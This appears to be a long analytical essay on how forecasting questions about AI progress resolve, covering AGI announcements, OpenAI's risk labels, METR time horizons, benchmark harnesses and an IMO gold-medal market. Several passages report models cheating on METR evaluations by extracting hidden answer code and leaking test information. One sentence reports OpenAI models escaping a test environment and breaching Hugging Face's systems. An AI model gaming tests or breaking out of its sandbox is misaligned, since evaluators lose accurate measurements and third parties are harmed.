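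The remarks evidently did not settle the question at once. On 7 September, four days after the launch, Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026) still promised readers odds on what OpenAI would announce before 2027. The same briefing would have been harder to dismiss under the looser wording of Manifold's GPT-5 question, which accepted statements key executives made on release. Both questions are about a company saying that it has AGI, but they could resolve differently because of the verb "announces".

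The Huang in Benzinga's headline is the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra. On 6 September he declared on X that AGI had arrived. His post did not count for Polymarket's question, because he does not represent OpenAI. But Brockman then shared it and added that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one", as quoted in Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). Traders now had to decide whether OpenAI's president had made an announcement himself by sharing one from another company. He probably had not, especially as his comment does not commit him to any particular model.

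Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that stock market investors hardly reacted to Huang's post. One would expect this if the word "AGI" added little to what they already knew. Astra's test results had been public for three days, and Huang gave no new ones.

Anyone forecasting the contract also has to know how differently the executives talk about AGI. In January 2025, after rumours spread that OpenAI had secretly built AGI, Sam Altman told enthusiasts to lower their expectations (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*). Days before the Astra launch, he reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and, at best, an irrelevant marketing term (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra: OpenAI says the AGI era is here*). Brockman was much more willing to use the term. A forecaster might therefore have benefited from finding out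 which of them would speak to reporters on launch day, even though that has nothing to do with how good the model is.

### The AGI clause in the Microsoft agreement

For several years, an announcement could also have had large financial consequences. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its biggest early investor, limited some of Microsoft's rights to the period before AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) covers the terms from 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", to April 2026.

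The two companies needed a way to tell when that period had ended. OpenAI's Charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which would be hard to apply in a contract dispute. Under their 2023 agreement, as The Information reported, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This definition replaces the capability with something countable, much as a forecasting question does, and has the same weakness. OpenAI might fail to meet it with a highly capable system sold cheaply, or meet it with a fairly unimpressive one that had a very large market.

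In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and remain the exclusive cloud provider for OpenAI's API, until AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, the companies said the definition of AGI and the procedure had not changed.

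On 27 April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft changed the agreement again. Microsoft keeps a licence through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Verge both read that phrase as the end of the AGI clause. Brockman's remarks in September support that reading. He told the reporter who asked about a formal declaration that the term no longer had a contractual trigger.

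It is unclear whether removing the clause should have raised or lowered the forecast. Before April, OpenAI had a commercial reason to declare AGI, since Microsoft would have lost its exclusivity. It also had reason to be careful, because a panel of outsiders could have contradicted it in public and Microsoft, its largest partner, would have had every incentive to fight the declaration. Once the clause was gone, a declaration no longer brought that reward or those risks. Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term that OpenAI can now use to its advantage with no downside.

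Polymarket's price fell from 19% two days before the new agreement to 14% three weeks after it. If the chance of an announcement was the same every day, the passage of time would account for less than two points of that drop. Traders may have decided that OpenAI had lost its main motive for making one, but in a market this small, a few people selling could just as easily have moved the price.

Under the October 2025 terms, "Will the panel verify AGI?" would have been a better forecasting question than the one Polymarket asked, because a Yes would have required people outside OpenAI to examine the evidence and agree. It would still have depended on OpenAI declaring AGI first, and on a definition the public hadn't seen in full. Forecasters can no longer ask this question because the panel is gone.

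### What an announcement would reveal

The value of an announcement as evidence depends on two probabilities. Let a be the chance that OpenAI announces AGI if it has built one, by whatever definition the reader prefers, and b the chance that it announces AGI if it hasn't. By Bayes' rule,

odds after a Yes = odds before × a / b

odds after a No = odds before × (1 − a) / (1 − b)

A reader might think there is a 25% chance that OpenAI will have AGI by the end of 2026, and put the chance of an announcement at 24% if it does (a) and 8% if it does not (b). The overall chance of an announcement is then 0.25 × 0.24 + 0.75 × 0.08 = 0.12, the same as the price in early June. A Yes would raise this reader's estimate that OpenAI has AGI from 25% to 50%, and a No would lower it to about 22%.

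If the claim then becomes easier to make, so that a rises to 36% and b to 24%, the fair price more than doubles, from 12% to 27%, even though the reader's opinion of the technology hasn't changed. A Yes would also be weaker evidence than before, raising the reader's belief to only 33%. Someone who took the rise in price as a sign that OpenAI had made a breakthrough would be wrong.

The value of b might be well above zero. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* notes that "Welcome to the AGI era" came ahead of a planned stock market listing, while accepting that Brockman may be right. A company about to sell shares has an obvious reason to use such a phrase. Gary Marcus, a researcher and longstanding critic of the industry's claims, objected that Huang had given neither evidence nor a definition. Business Today reports that Astra met one or two of the ten points in Marcus's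 own definition.

OpenAI's published results don't establish that Astra meets the Charter's definition either. Business Standard reports that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer; 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks; and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow. It also took about 40 minutes per OSWorld task, down from 75 for its predecessor. These tests are closer to the Charter's definition than puzzles are, and the results are good, but they don't show that Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The launch also omitted one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of such work, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* points out. The ARC Prize Foundation, whose puzzle benchmark Astra had nearly saturated under one test set-up, said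 it was not claiming that the model was AGI, according to Information Age (2026). So if Brockman had spoken a little more plainly and the contract had resolved Yes, many informed people would have said the capability named in the question was still missing.

The opposite error, a No when the capability exists, could happen if Brockman's prediction comes true. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes him as saying that people looking back in a couple of years would probably date the creation of AGI to "about this time". If OpenAI reaches that conclusion in 2028 and announces then that it built AGI in 2026, the contract for 2026 will have resolved No long before. An executive who shares Altman's low opinion of the term might never announce it.

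The contract therefore does badly on both of Dafoe's conditions, because a is low when it should be close to 1 and b is higher than it should be. The Angry Birds question had only the first problem. It could miss a capability that nobody had bothered to demonstrate, but no one could make it resolve Yes just by claiming to have the capability.

### Risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models

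OpenAI also makes statements about itself through its Preparedness Framework, its policy for testing models for dangerous capabilities, assigning them a level and deciding what safeguards they need. AI Digest, which publishes explainers and forecasts about AI, asked about these levels in its forecasting survey for 2025. These questions look better than the ones about AGI because the framework describes what each level means and OpenAI normally publishes the result.

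Questions about the risk levels OpenAI assigns to its models depend on the company keeping its Preparedness Framework as it is. In April 2025, OpenAI revised the framework, keeping the "High" and "Critical" levels but dropping "Low" and "Medium", and stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category. After that, a question about a model's persuasion level had no source to resolve it, however persuasive models became. In the other categories, a forecast of a rise from Low to Medium could no longer be scored, because OpenAI now reported only whether a model had reached High.

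Three classifications followed. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on the web, as High in biology as a precaution, saying it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. In September it designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. Fried explains that Critical means a model can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

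A question on whether OpenAI would declare a High model in biology by the end of 2025 would have resolved Yes on the first of these. The same question about cybersecurity would have resolved No, five weeks before the second. Because the Yes came from OpenAI saying that it wasn't sure, the two answers don't show that AI was more dangerous in biology than in hacking, though a reader comparing them might well infer that.

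A precautionary label follows from a comparison of two mistakes. The company can restrict a harmless model, which wastes money and annoys customers, or it can release a dangerous one without proper safeguards. If p is its probability that the model has crossed the threshold, applying the label is the cheaper choice when

p × (cost of missing a dangerous model) > (1 − p) × (cost of needless safeguards)

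If leaving a dangerous model unlabelled is nine times as bad as labelling a safe one, the company should apply the label once the probability that a model is dangerous passes 10%. Ten models that each had a 20% chance of being dangerous would all get the label, though on average only two would deserve it. OpenAI hasn't published a cut-off of this kind, and its safety staff may not think in these terms, but any precautionary rule has a similar effect.

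When a question resolves on what a company says about its own model, forecasters have to predict how cautious the company will be as well as what the model can do. Two companies with identical models but different cut-offs would declare different levels. A company can also change its cut-off. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and breached Hugging Face's systems. After such an incident, a company might start labelling models that it would previously have passed, making a question about its next label more likely to resolve Yes with no change in the models.

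However, even a precautionary label rests on test evidence. OpenAI can't honestly say it is unable to rule out a dangerous capability if the model fails every test badly, and earlier models did not get these labels. A High label should therefore raise a reader's estimate of what the model can do, even if it doesn't prove that the model has crossed the threshold. In the formula for AGI announcements, a is close to 1 because a cautious company rarely misses a dangerous model, and b, although too high, is well below 1.

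The reply is strongest for Astra. In early August OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out the Critical level. By the launch, according to Business Standard, it reported that Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks from software flaws. OpenAI also reported that during testing the model had found and used two previously unknown flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in Google's browser. An unknown flaw in a widely used and heavily scrutinised program is close to what the definition describes. This label was therefore based on much more than doubt, though outsiders' measurements still matter because OpenAI ran the tests and judged the results itself.

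Unlike Brockman's remarks, the label also came with commercial sacrifices. OpenAI delayed Astra to add safety testing and restricted the most powerful cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. A company has less reason to exaggerate when doing so loses it sales. It might even be tempted to understate the level, which would make a High or Critical label stronger evidence than it appears. But "too dangerous to release in full" is also flattering publicity, and it is hard to say how much that makes up for the lost sales.

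A developer's label can cover abilities that the public cannot use and a leaderboard cannot rank. But the date of the label is no better a guide to progress than a launch date. OpenAI was already testing Astra in early August but did not label it Critical until 1 September, so a contract on whether OpenAI would label a model Critical by 31 August would have resolved No.

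## Questions that depend on how an evaluator measures

A question writer who does not want to rely on a developer's own tests might prefer an outside evaluator's number. The best known is the "time horizon" reported by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR publishes its method in detail and has no model to sell, but it still has to decide which models to test, which tasks to use and what to do when a model cheats. Anyone who forecasts "the highest time horizon METR reports by the end of the year" therefore has to forecast those decisions as well as what the models can do.

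### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. METR pays professionals in those fields to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of how long their successful attempts took, so if one person took an hour and another took four, the task counts as two hours long. If METR has no successful attempt, a researcher estimates the length.

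A model then attempts every task several times, and METR records each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR now runs each task six times, according to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

Finally, METR fits a curve that relates success to task length. METR (2026) gives the formula in a March post on its modelling assumptions, and it simplifies to

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

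where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. METR chooses the h and β that make the recorded passes and fails most probable. It gives each task in a family of n similar tasks a weight of 1/√n, so four near-copies count as two tasks. The same curve read at 80% gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

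In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. With those values, the curve predicts a 75% success rate on a two-hour task and 40% on a 24-hour task. The suite had about 230 tasks and none longer than 30 hours, so little data constrained the upper end of the curve.

### One model with several horizons

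METR corrected a mistake in this calculation on 3 March 2026. Its software had been penalizing steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. A very strong model passes most of the tasks in the suite, so its curve falls to 50% near or beyond the edge of the data, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

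METR added Opus 4.6 to its page on 20 February. If the correction reduced that model's horizon by the full 20%, the earlier figure was about 15 hours. A question on whether any model would reach 13 hours could then have resolved Yes at the end of February and No at the end of March, even though the model and test runs were the same. The question's writer would need to specify in the rules whether later corrections count, as Kalshi does for its Arena contracts.

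The March post also includes other analyses of the data. Capping task length at 8 hours lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by only 10 to 15%, but the other three changes in the table each lowered it by more than 20%.

| Choice of analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 11 h 59 min |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | roughly 10 to 11 h |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
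| Adjust for errors in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Leave out tasks that METR has made public | 7 h 11 min |

The 9-hour figure is an odd one. A model that never failed a short task would be better than the real Opus 4.6, yet its measured horizon would be a quarter shorter. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, and the fitted curve has to be shallow to allow for that. Without those failures the curve becomes steeper and drops to 50% sooner. A forecaster who correctly predicted that the next model would stop making silly mistakes, and would otherwise be no better, ought to have predicted a lower 50% horizon. (The 80% horizon would nearly double, which is the more sensible result.)

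Removing the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon by nearly five hours, mostly because of a handful of tasks from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. Opus 4.6 did far better on these than its predecessor, and on one the success rate rose from 0% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate. So a few tasks of a kind that suited Opus 4.6 accounted for 40% of its horizon.

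Most of these alternatives stay within METR's confidence intervals, which often span a factor of two in each direction. But a question with a threshold normally resolves on the central estimate alone, so an alternative within the interval could still change the resolution.

### Which models METR tests, and when

METR warns readers not to treat its page as a complete record of the most capable models. It has limited staff and favours evaluations that are relevant to the risks of autonomous AI. In August 2026 the page listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among the recent models without a time horizon. Opus 4.7 had led the Artificial Analysis index in April, so a question about the highest time horizon METR reported could miss a model that was the best available by another measure.

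An evaluation typically takes at least one or two weeks, because test runs break and people have to review suspicious results. Opus 4.6 appeared on METR's page 15 days after its release. A model released in the second half of December will therefore probably miss a year-end deadline unless METR had access beforehand. The delay can be much longer. METR added nothing between 8 May and mid-August, although Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 during that time.

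Testing a model doesn't always produce a time horizon, either. In September, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a test of rating conceptual arguments. METR wanted to judge whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and five well-chosen tasks may be better for that than 230 mostly easier ones. But such a report can't be used to resolve a forecasting question that needs a time horizon.

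Naming another website as the source would not avoid these problems. The *METR Time Horizons* page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, takes its values directly from METR.

### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with its standard agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Its intermediate submissions also included code that revealed information about a task's hidden tests.

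METR normally marks such attempts as failures, but it also calculated the result of discarding them or counting them as successes. Suppose a question had asked, "Will METR report a 50% time horizon of at least 24 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol?"

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimate | 95% interval | Resolution at 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's rule) | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h | No |
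| Discard | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h | Yes |
| Count as successes | over 270 h | none given | Yes |

A resolver would most likely choose No, because 11.3 hours comes from METR's standard method. But a holder of Yes shares could point out that METR also published figures of 71 and 270 hours, and that the question says only "report". Someone else could argue that none of the three figures should count, since METR considers none of them robust measurements. If the question had required an entry on METR's results page, Sol would have had no value in mid-August.

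Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task properly, but nobody knows that, because it took a shortcut. Counting the attempt as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Without cheating, Sol would presumably have scored somewhere between 11.3 and 270 hours, a range too wide to help anyone judge whether a model can do a day's programming. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for a strong model.

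METR believes that the prompts in its software and the exact wording of the task instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. A clearer instruction might therefore change the result of a 24-hour question even if the model stays the same.

METR judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art on software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This judgement is more informative than any of the three estimates, but it would be hard to write into resolution criteria. OpenAI also had to approve the report before METR could publish it. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but notes that OpenAI could have blocked conclusions about risk that rested on confidential information.

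Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under the standard rule. Sol's result would not have changed the highest horizon on record under that rule, but it would have exceeded that record several times over under either of the other treatments.

Sol may not have been the first model with this problem. Smith's machine-written news report, *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, gives GPT-5.4 a time horizon of 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours if cheating counts. If those figures are right, the resolution of a question with a 10-hour threshold could already have depended on the scoring rule in April.

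### The arrival of longer tasks

A test with no tasks longer than 30 hours gives little information about a model that completes most of them. METR (2026) wrote in its February progress report that its suite was "nearly saturated". In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

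An estimate of "at least 16 hours" resolves a question with a threshold of 12 hours but not one with a threshold of 20. A strict resolver would choose No on the 20-hour question because METR had not reported 20 hours, even though the interval is wide enough that the true value could easily be higher than that. METR's general policy is to publish an estimate once the model is public and METR is confident in the number. That is a good policy for an evaluator, but in 2026 it made the strongest models the least likely to get a precise value.

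On 20 November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

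If that refers to the 50% horizon and a working week is 40 hours, the highest published value rose from "at least 16 hours" to about 40 in a single update. Astra had been on the market for eleven weeks by then. Someone forecasting on 1 November whether the published value would reach 24 hours could have been certain that Astra was good enough and still have had to guess whether METR would finish its new tasks before the deadline. The accuracy of the forecast probably depended more on that guess than on how much the forecaster knew about Astra.

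The question's wording would then have to allow for the new suite. A number based on different tasks might not count for a question about "Time Horizon 1.1", the version METR used from January. There is some precedent for treating successive versions as one series. When METR (2026) moved to version 1.1, the new estimates mostly fell within the old confidence intervals. But METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. A question that compares a new model with an old one may therefore lack estimates from the same version for both.

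Measurements can also fall behind model releases within days. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, three days before METR's update. The answer to a question about the highest horizon at the end of December may depend on whether METR has a number for that model by then.

### Forecasts by METR's staff and by an expert panel

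In an informal poll about future time horizons, METR's staff gave forecasts on the condition that METR would publish a comparable number. This let them forecast how good the models would be without also predicting whether METR would have time to publish one. Around that time, METR had estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

However, the condition is not neutral, because METR finds weaker models easier to measure. Suppose that the best model at the end of a year is equally likely to have a true horizon of 12 hours or 48 hours, and that METR would publish a comparable number with probability 0.9 in the 12-hour case but only 0.3 in the 48-hour case. Given that a number appears, the chance of 48 hours is

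0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9) = 25%

An honest conditional forecast would therefore lean towards slower progress than the forecaster expected. Someone who read it as an unconditional prediction would underestimate how fast AI was improving. The bias disappears if METR introduces longer tasks in time and counts the results as comparable.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts, whose median forecast for the 80% horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. The highest measured value had already reached 3 hours 6 minutes in May, only 18 minutes short of that forecast. If horizons kept doubling every four months, as Newsroom America reports they had been, the 80% horizon would reach the forecast about 16 days later and be about 12 hours by the end of December.

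The panel may have expected progress to slow, but someone who expected rapid progress could also have sensibly answered 3.4 hours if they thought METR's suite had run out of tasks hard enough to show it. The measured horizon also depends on the method used. The March post found that other reasonable curves could raise a recent model's 80% horizon by as much as 100%, and a 10% rise in the May value would have been enough to pass the panel's median.

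### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3 and a corrected FrontierMath

Choices by evaluators other than METR can also decide a question. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that tests how efficiently a system learns the rules of an unfamiliar environment. GPT-6 Astra had two ARC-AGI-3 scores on the day it launched, 62.7% and 99.9%. According to Live Science, they came from different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* describes it as handling the model's prompts, tools, memory and recovery from errors.

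The benchmark's operator, the ARC Prize Foundation, obtained 62.7% with its Standard harness, which treats every developer's model alike. The 99.9% came from a "Provider Adapter" harness with OpenAI's features for managing the model's context, the material it keeps available while it works.

Suppose a question asked whether any AI model would score at least 80% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of September. It would resolve No on the Standard harness and Yes with the Provider Adapter. If the criteria said only "as reported by the ARC Prize Foundation", either resolution would be defensible. A forecaster would have needed to predict how much OpenAI's software would help and whether the foundation would report the result.

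Both scores are legitimate, but they measure different things. The 99.9% is good evidence of what a well-equipped system can do, and with that harness Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The 62.7% is better for comparing one company's model with another's. A question writer has to decide in advance which of the two the question is meant to track.

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's test of very advanced mathematics, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The new Tier 4 has 43 problems instead of 50, and GPT-6 Astra later scored 97.6% on it.

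Suppose forecasters in 2025 had been asked whether any model would reach 90% on FrontierMath Tier 4 by the end of 2026. If the seven problems missing from the corrected set had wrong answers in the key, a system that correctly solved the other 43 would have scored 86% on the original set, and the question would have resolved No however good AI became at mathematics. Astra easily passes the 90% threshold on the corrected set. A cautious resolver might void the question because the benchmark it named no longer existed in the same form. The forecasters' main uncertainty would have been about errors in Epoch's answer key, which few people would have thought to consider.

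Yet the longer-term rise in scores is far too large for mistakes in the answer key to explain. The best score was about 5% when Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, and it later reached 97.6%. Even if 42% of the Tier 4 problems were faulty, and the early models had solved every one of those without receiving credit, their true score would have been below 50%.

### What the time horizon still reveals

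METR's numbers show an improvement under every method, though its size depends on the method. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Six months later, Opus 4.6 reached 11 hours 59 minutes. The analysis in the March post that gives the lowest estimate, which leaves out public tasks and adjusts for errors in task lengths, still puts Opus 4.6 at just over 5 hours, more than twice GPT-5's value.

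When a quantity doubles every four months, an estimate off by a factor of two is off by about four months of progress. As with publication dates and the MATH record, that error matters much less over several years. Forecasters could therefore learn quite a lot from a stable series of time horizons, provided METR kept testing the leading models and had enough long tasks to measure them.

*How to game the METR plot* argues that once METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves one additional task is almost guaranteed to continue the trend, especially as METR tends to add models that it expects to advance the frontier. The argument about model selection is weak for a question about the highest value, which only a frontier model can change. The argument about the curve is stronger, since a few research tasks greatly raised the estimated horizon of Opus 4.6. But METR also fitted curves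 without assuming a logistic shape, and across reasonable methods the model's 50% horizon varied by a factor of only about 1.5.

A stronger objection concerns the tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses companies' data about their own work to argue that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overstate the length of task that AI can complete in real research. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate without human help rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

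METR's formula can be applied to these rates by giving each group a typical task length, about 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 for the longer ones. The 50% horizon on OpenAI's research work is then roughly 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. With only two points per month, this calculation is very rough, but it is enough to show the difference in level, since a working-week horizon on METR's new suite is about 18 times the October figure.

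The growth rates are much closer. On these figures, OpenAI's 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while Faisal gives 3.6 months for METR's. At 80% success, the calculated horizon barely grew, from about 13 minutes to 16, which fits Naam's observation that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied. The 80% result deserves less weight because the calculation extends the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the two groups. Still, METR's series looks like a reasonable guide to whether AI is getting better at research work, though a poor one for judging how long a task an employer could hand over today.

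METR itself has warned about this gap. Its tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and it compares models with people who are new to a project. A two-hour task is one that a freelancer with little background could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the code might need much less time. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and worse still when people judged all of the work instead of running an automatic check.

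For the November update, METR tested some work of that kind. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider a single one useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In a separate test on real tasks from Epoch's own work, none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Someone who wanted to track good judgement in research could have forecast METR's time horizon perfectly through the first ten months of 2026 and learned little about that judgement, because METR calculated the time horizon from tasks whose answers a program could check.

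## Predicting the person or the vote that decides

After an evaluator publishes a number or a company makes a claim, somebody still has to decide whether it fits the question's wording. The answer is usually obvious, but when it isn't, forecasters have to predict how a particular person, or a few hundred voters, will interpret that wording. Traders spent years on one such problem in a market about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which the world's top school pupils attempt six problems over two days.

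### A market that either of two people could settle

In the February 2022 post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about advanced AI. Christiano gave about an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at an International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. They staked only credibility, and a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky one "bit" of it because he had given the event twice the probability. A reader of the post then set up a market on the play-money site Manifold.

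Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* would resolve Yes if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Its description quoted both men's forecasts, which differed slightly. Christiano's was about an AI "built before the IMO", while Yudkowsky said he was forecasting whether the capability would exist by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky had noticed that the IMO Grand Challenge, the proposal they were discussing, required entrants to open-source their system before the contest. He called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could make the official answer No even if the capability existed.

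The word "either" made Yes more likely in a doubtful case. Suppose an AI produces an arguable result, and there is a 20% chance that Christiano accepts it and a 50% chance that Yudkowsky does. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. If the rules had required both to accept it, the chance of Yes would have been 10%.

In April 2025 a trader on Manifold complained about this. The trader expected that by December models would have trained on the 2025 problems, and that some company would claim to have filtered them out. The correct ruling would then be No, but the trader was less than 20% sure that both men would rule that way. Someone with those beliefs should have valued Yes at 80% or more in that scenario, even while thinking that no AI had earned the medal.

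### Built before the contest

The phrase "built before the IMO" caused the longest argument. Early in 2025, a trader called AdamK wanted someone to test o3-mini, a new OpenAI model, on the 2024 problems. AdamK thought the result should count if the model earned gold and OpenAI could confirm that it had never seen the problems. Eric Neyman disagreed, in a comment that Manifold displayed beside a purchase of 10,000 units' worth of No shares. OpenAI had built o3-mini after the 2024 contest, so on his reading even a perfect score would not count. AdamK replied that the market depended on what the two men said, and that they could declare the bet settled "in spirit".

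The clause did help keep the question tied to mathematical ability. As another trader pointed out, a model trained after a contest may have seen the answers and could easily reproduce them. Requiring the model to exist before the contest is the surest way to rule that out, but it also excludes a later model that never saw the problems and could have solved them.

Christiano then joined the thread and said he would judge only on the 2025 contest. In a longer statement, he explained how he would rule on his bet. The software and computers had to exist before 15 July 2025. The system and its settings also had to be chosen by then, so that a company couldn't run a hundred systems and report whichever one won. The AI had 4.5 hours for each day's problems, like the human contestants, and would get no partial credit. He expected companies to grade their own attempts, and would accept the grade if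 it looked defensible.

He also said what he would assume when evidence was missing. If a company made its attempt within a week of the contest, and there was no clear evidence that it had adjusted the system after a failure, he would give it the benefit of the doubt. After a longer delay, he would be more suspicious. If nobody would disclose how long the system had run, and it seemed to need enormous computing power, he would assume it had taken too long. A forecaster who had read this could reasonably give the same system a better chance of a Yes if its developer was likely to attempt the problems and publish quickly.

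Christiano considered that the market might resolve against his own reading. He wrote that if Yudkowsky claimed victory because of a public attempt late in 2025, "we just weren't predicting the same event", but that the market would probably resolve Yes anyway.

Soon after the market opened in 2022, one trader pushed the probability from 58% to 40%. It reached about 85% in early 2025 and was at 82% in May, according to a copy of the page on Manifold. On 12 July, three days before Christiano's cut-off, it was 45%. Some traders had probably lost faith in the models, since o3 had done badly on olympiad problems and Google's best attempt the year before had taken days instead of hours. Others may have realised that a success in the autumn would probably not count. The price alone doesn't show which of these reasons led traders to sell.

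### Two gold medals in July 2025

OpenAI announced on Saturday 19 July that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the company's test conditions: two sessions of 4.5 hours, no tools or internet, the official problem statements, and proofs in ordinary language. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI made its claim right after the closing ceremony, while Google DeepMind waited until the following Monday. Willison (2025) notes in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google's system had solved the same five problems for the same score.

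The word "officially" in that title marks the main difference between the two claims. The Olympiad's own coordinators graded Google's proofs, while OpenAI recruited three former medallists to grade its own. Each problem is worth seven points, so 35 means full marks on five problems. That was the minimum for gold, and a grader who took one point off one proof would have brought the score below it. OpenAI published its proofs, so anyone competent could check them, but a question that required official grading would still have depended on Google's result.

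Christiano's criteria didn't require it. Both companies had made their attempts within his one-week window, and OpenAI's stated conditions matched his time limit. After OpenAI's announcement the market rose to 93%. One reader of the original post thought the result did not yet meet the bet's standards but was close to a win for Yudkowsky. Another thought it met Yudkowsky's version, which was about whether the technical capability existed. Yes was clearly the right ruling, because both claims were strong and only one had to be acknowledged.

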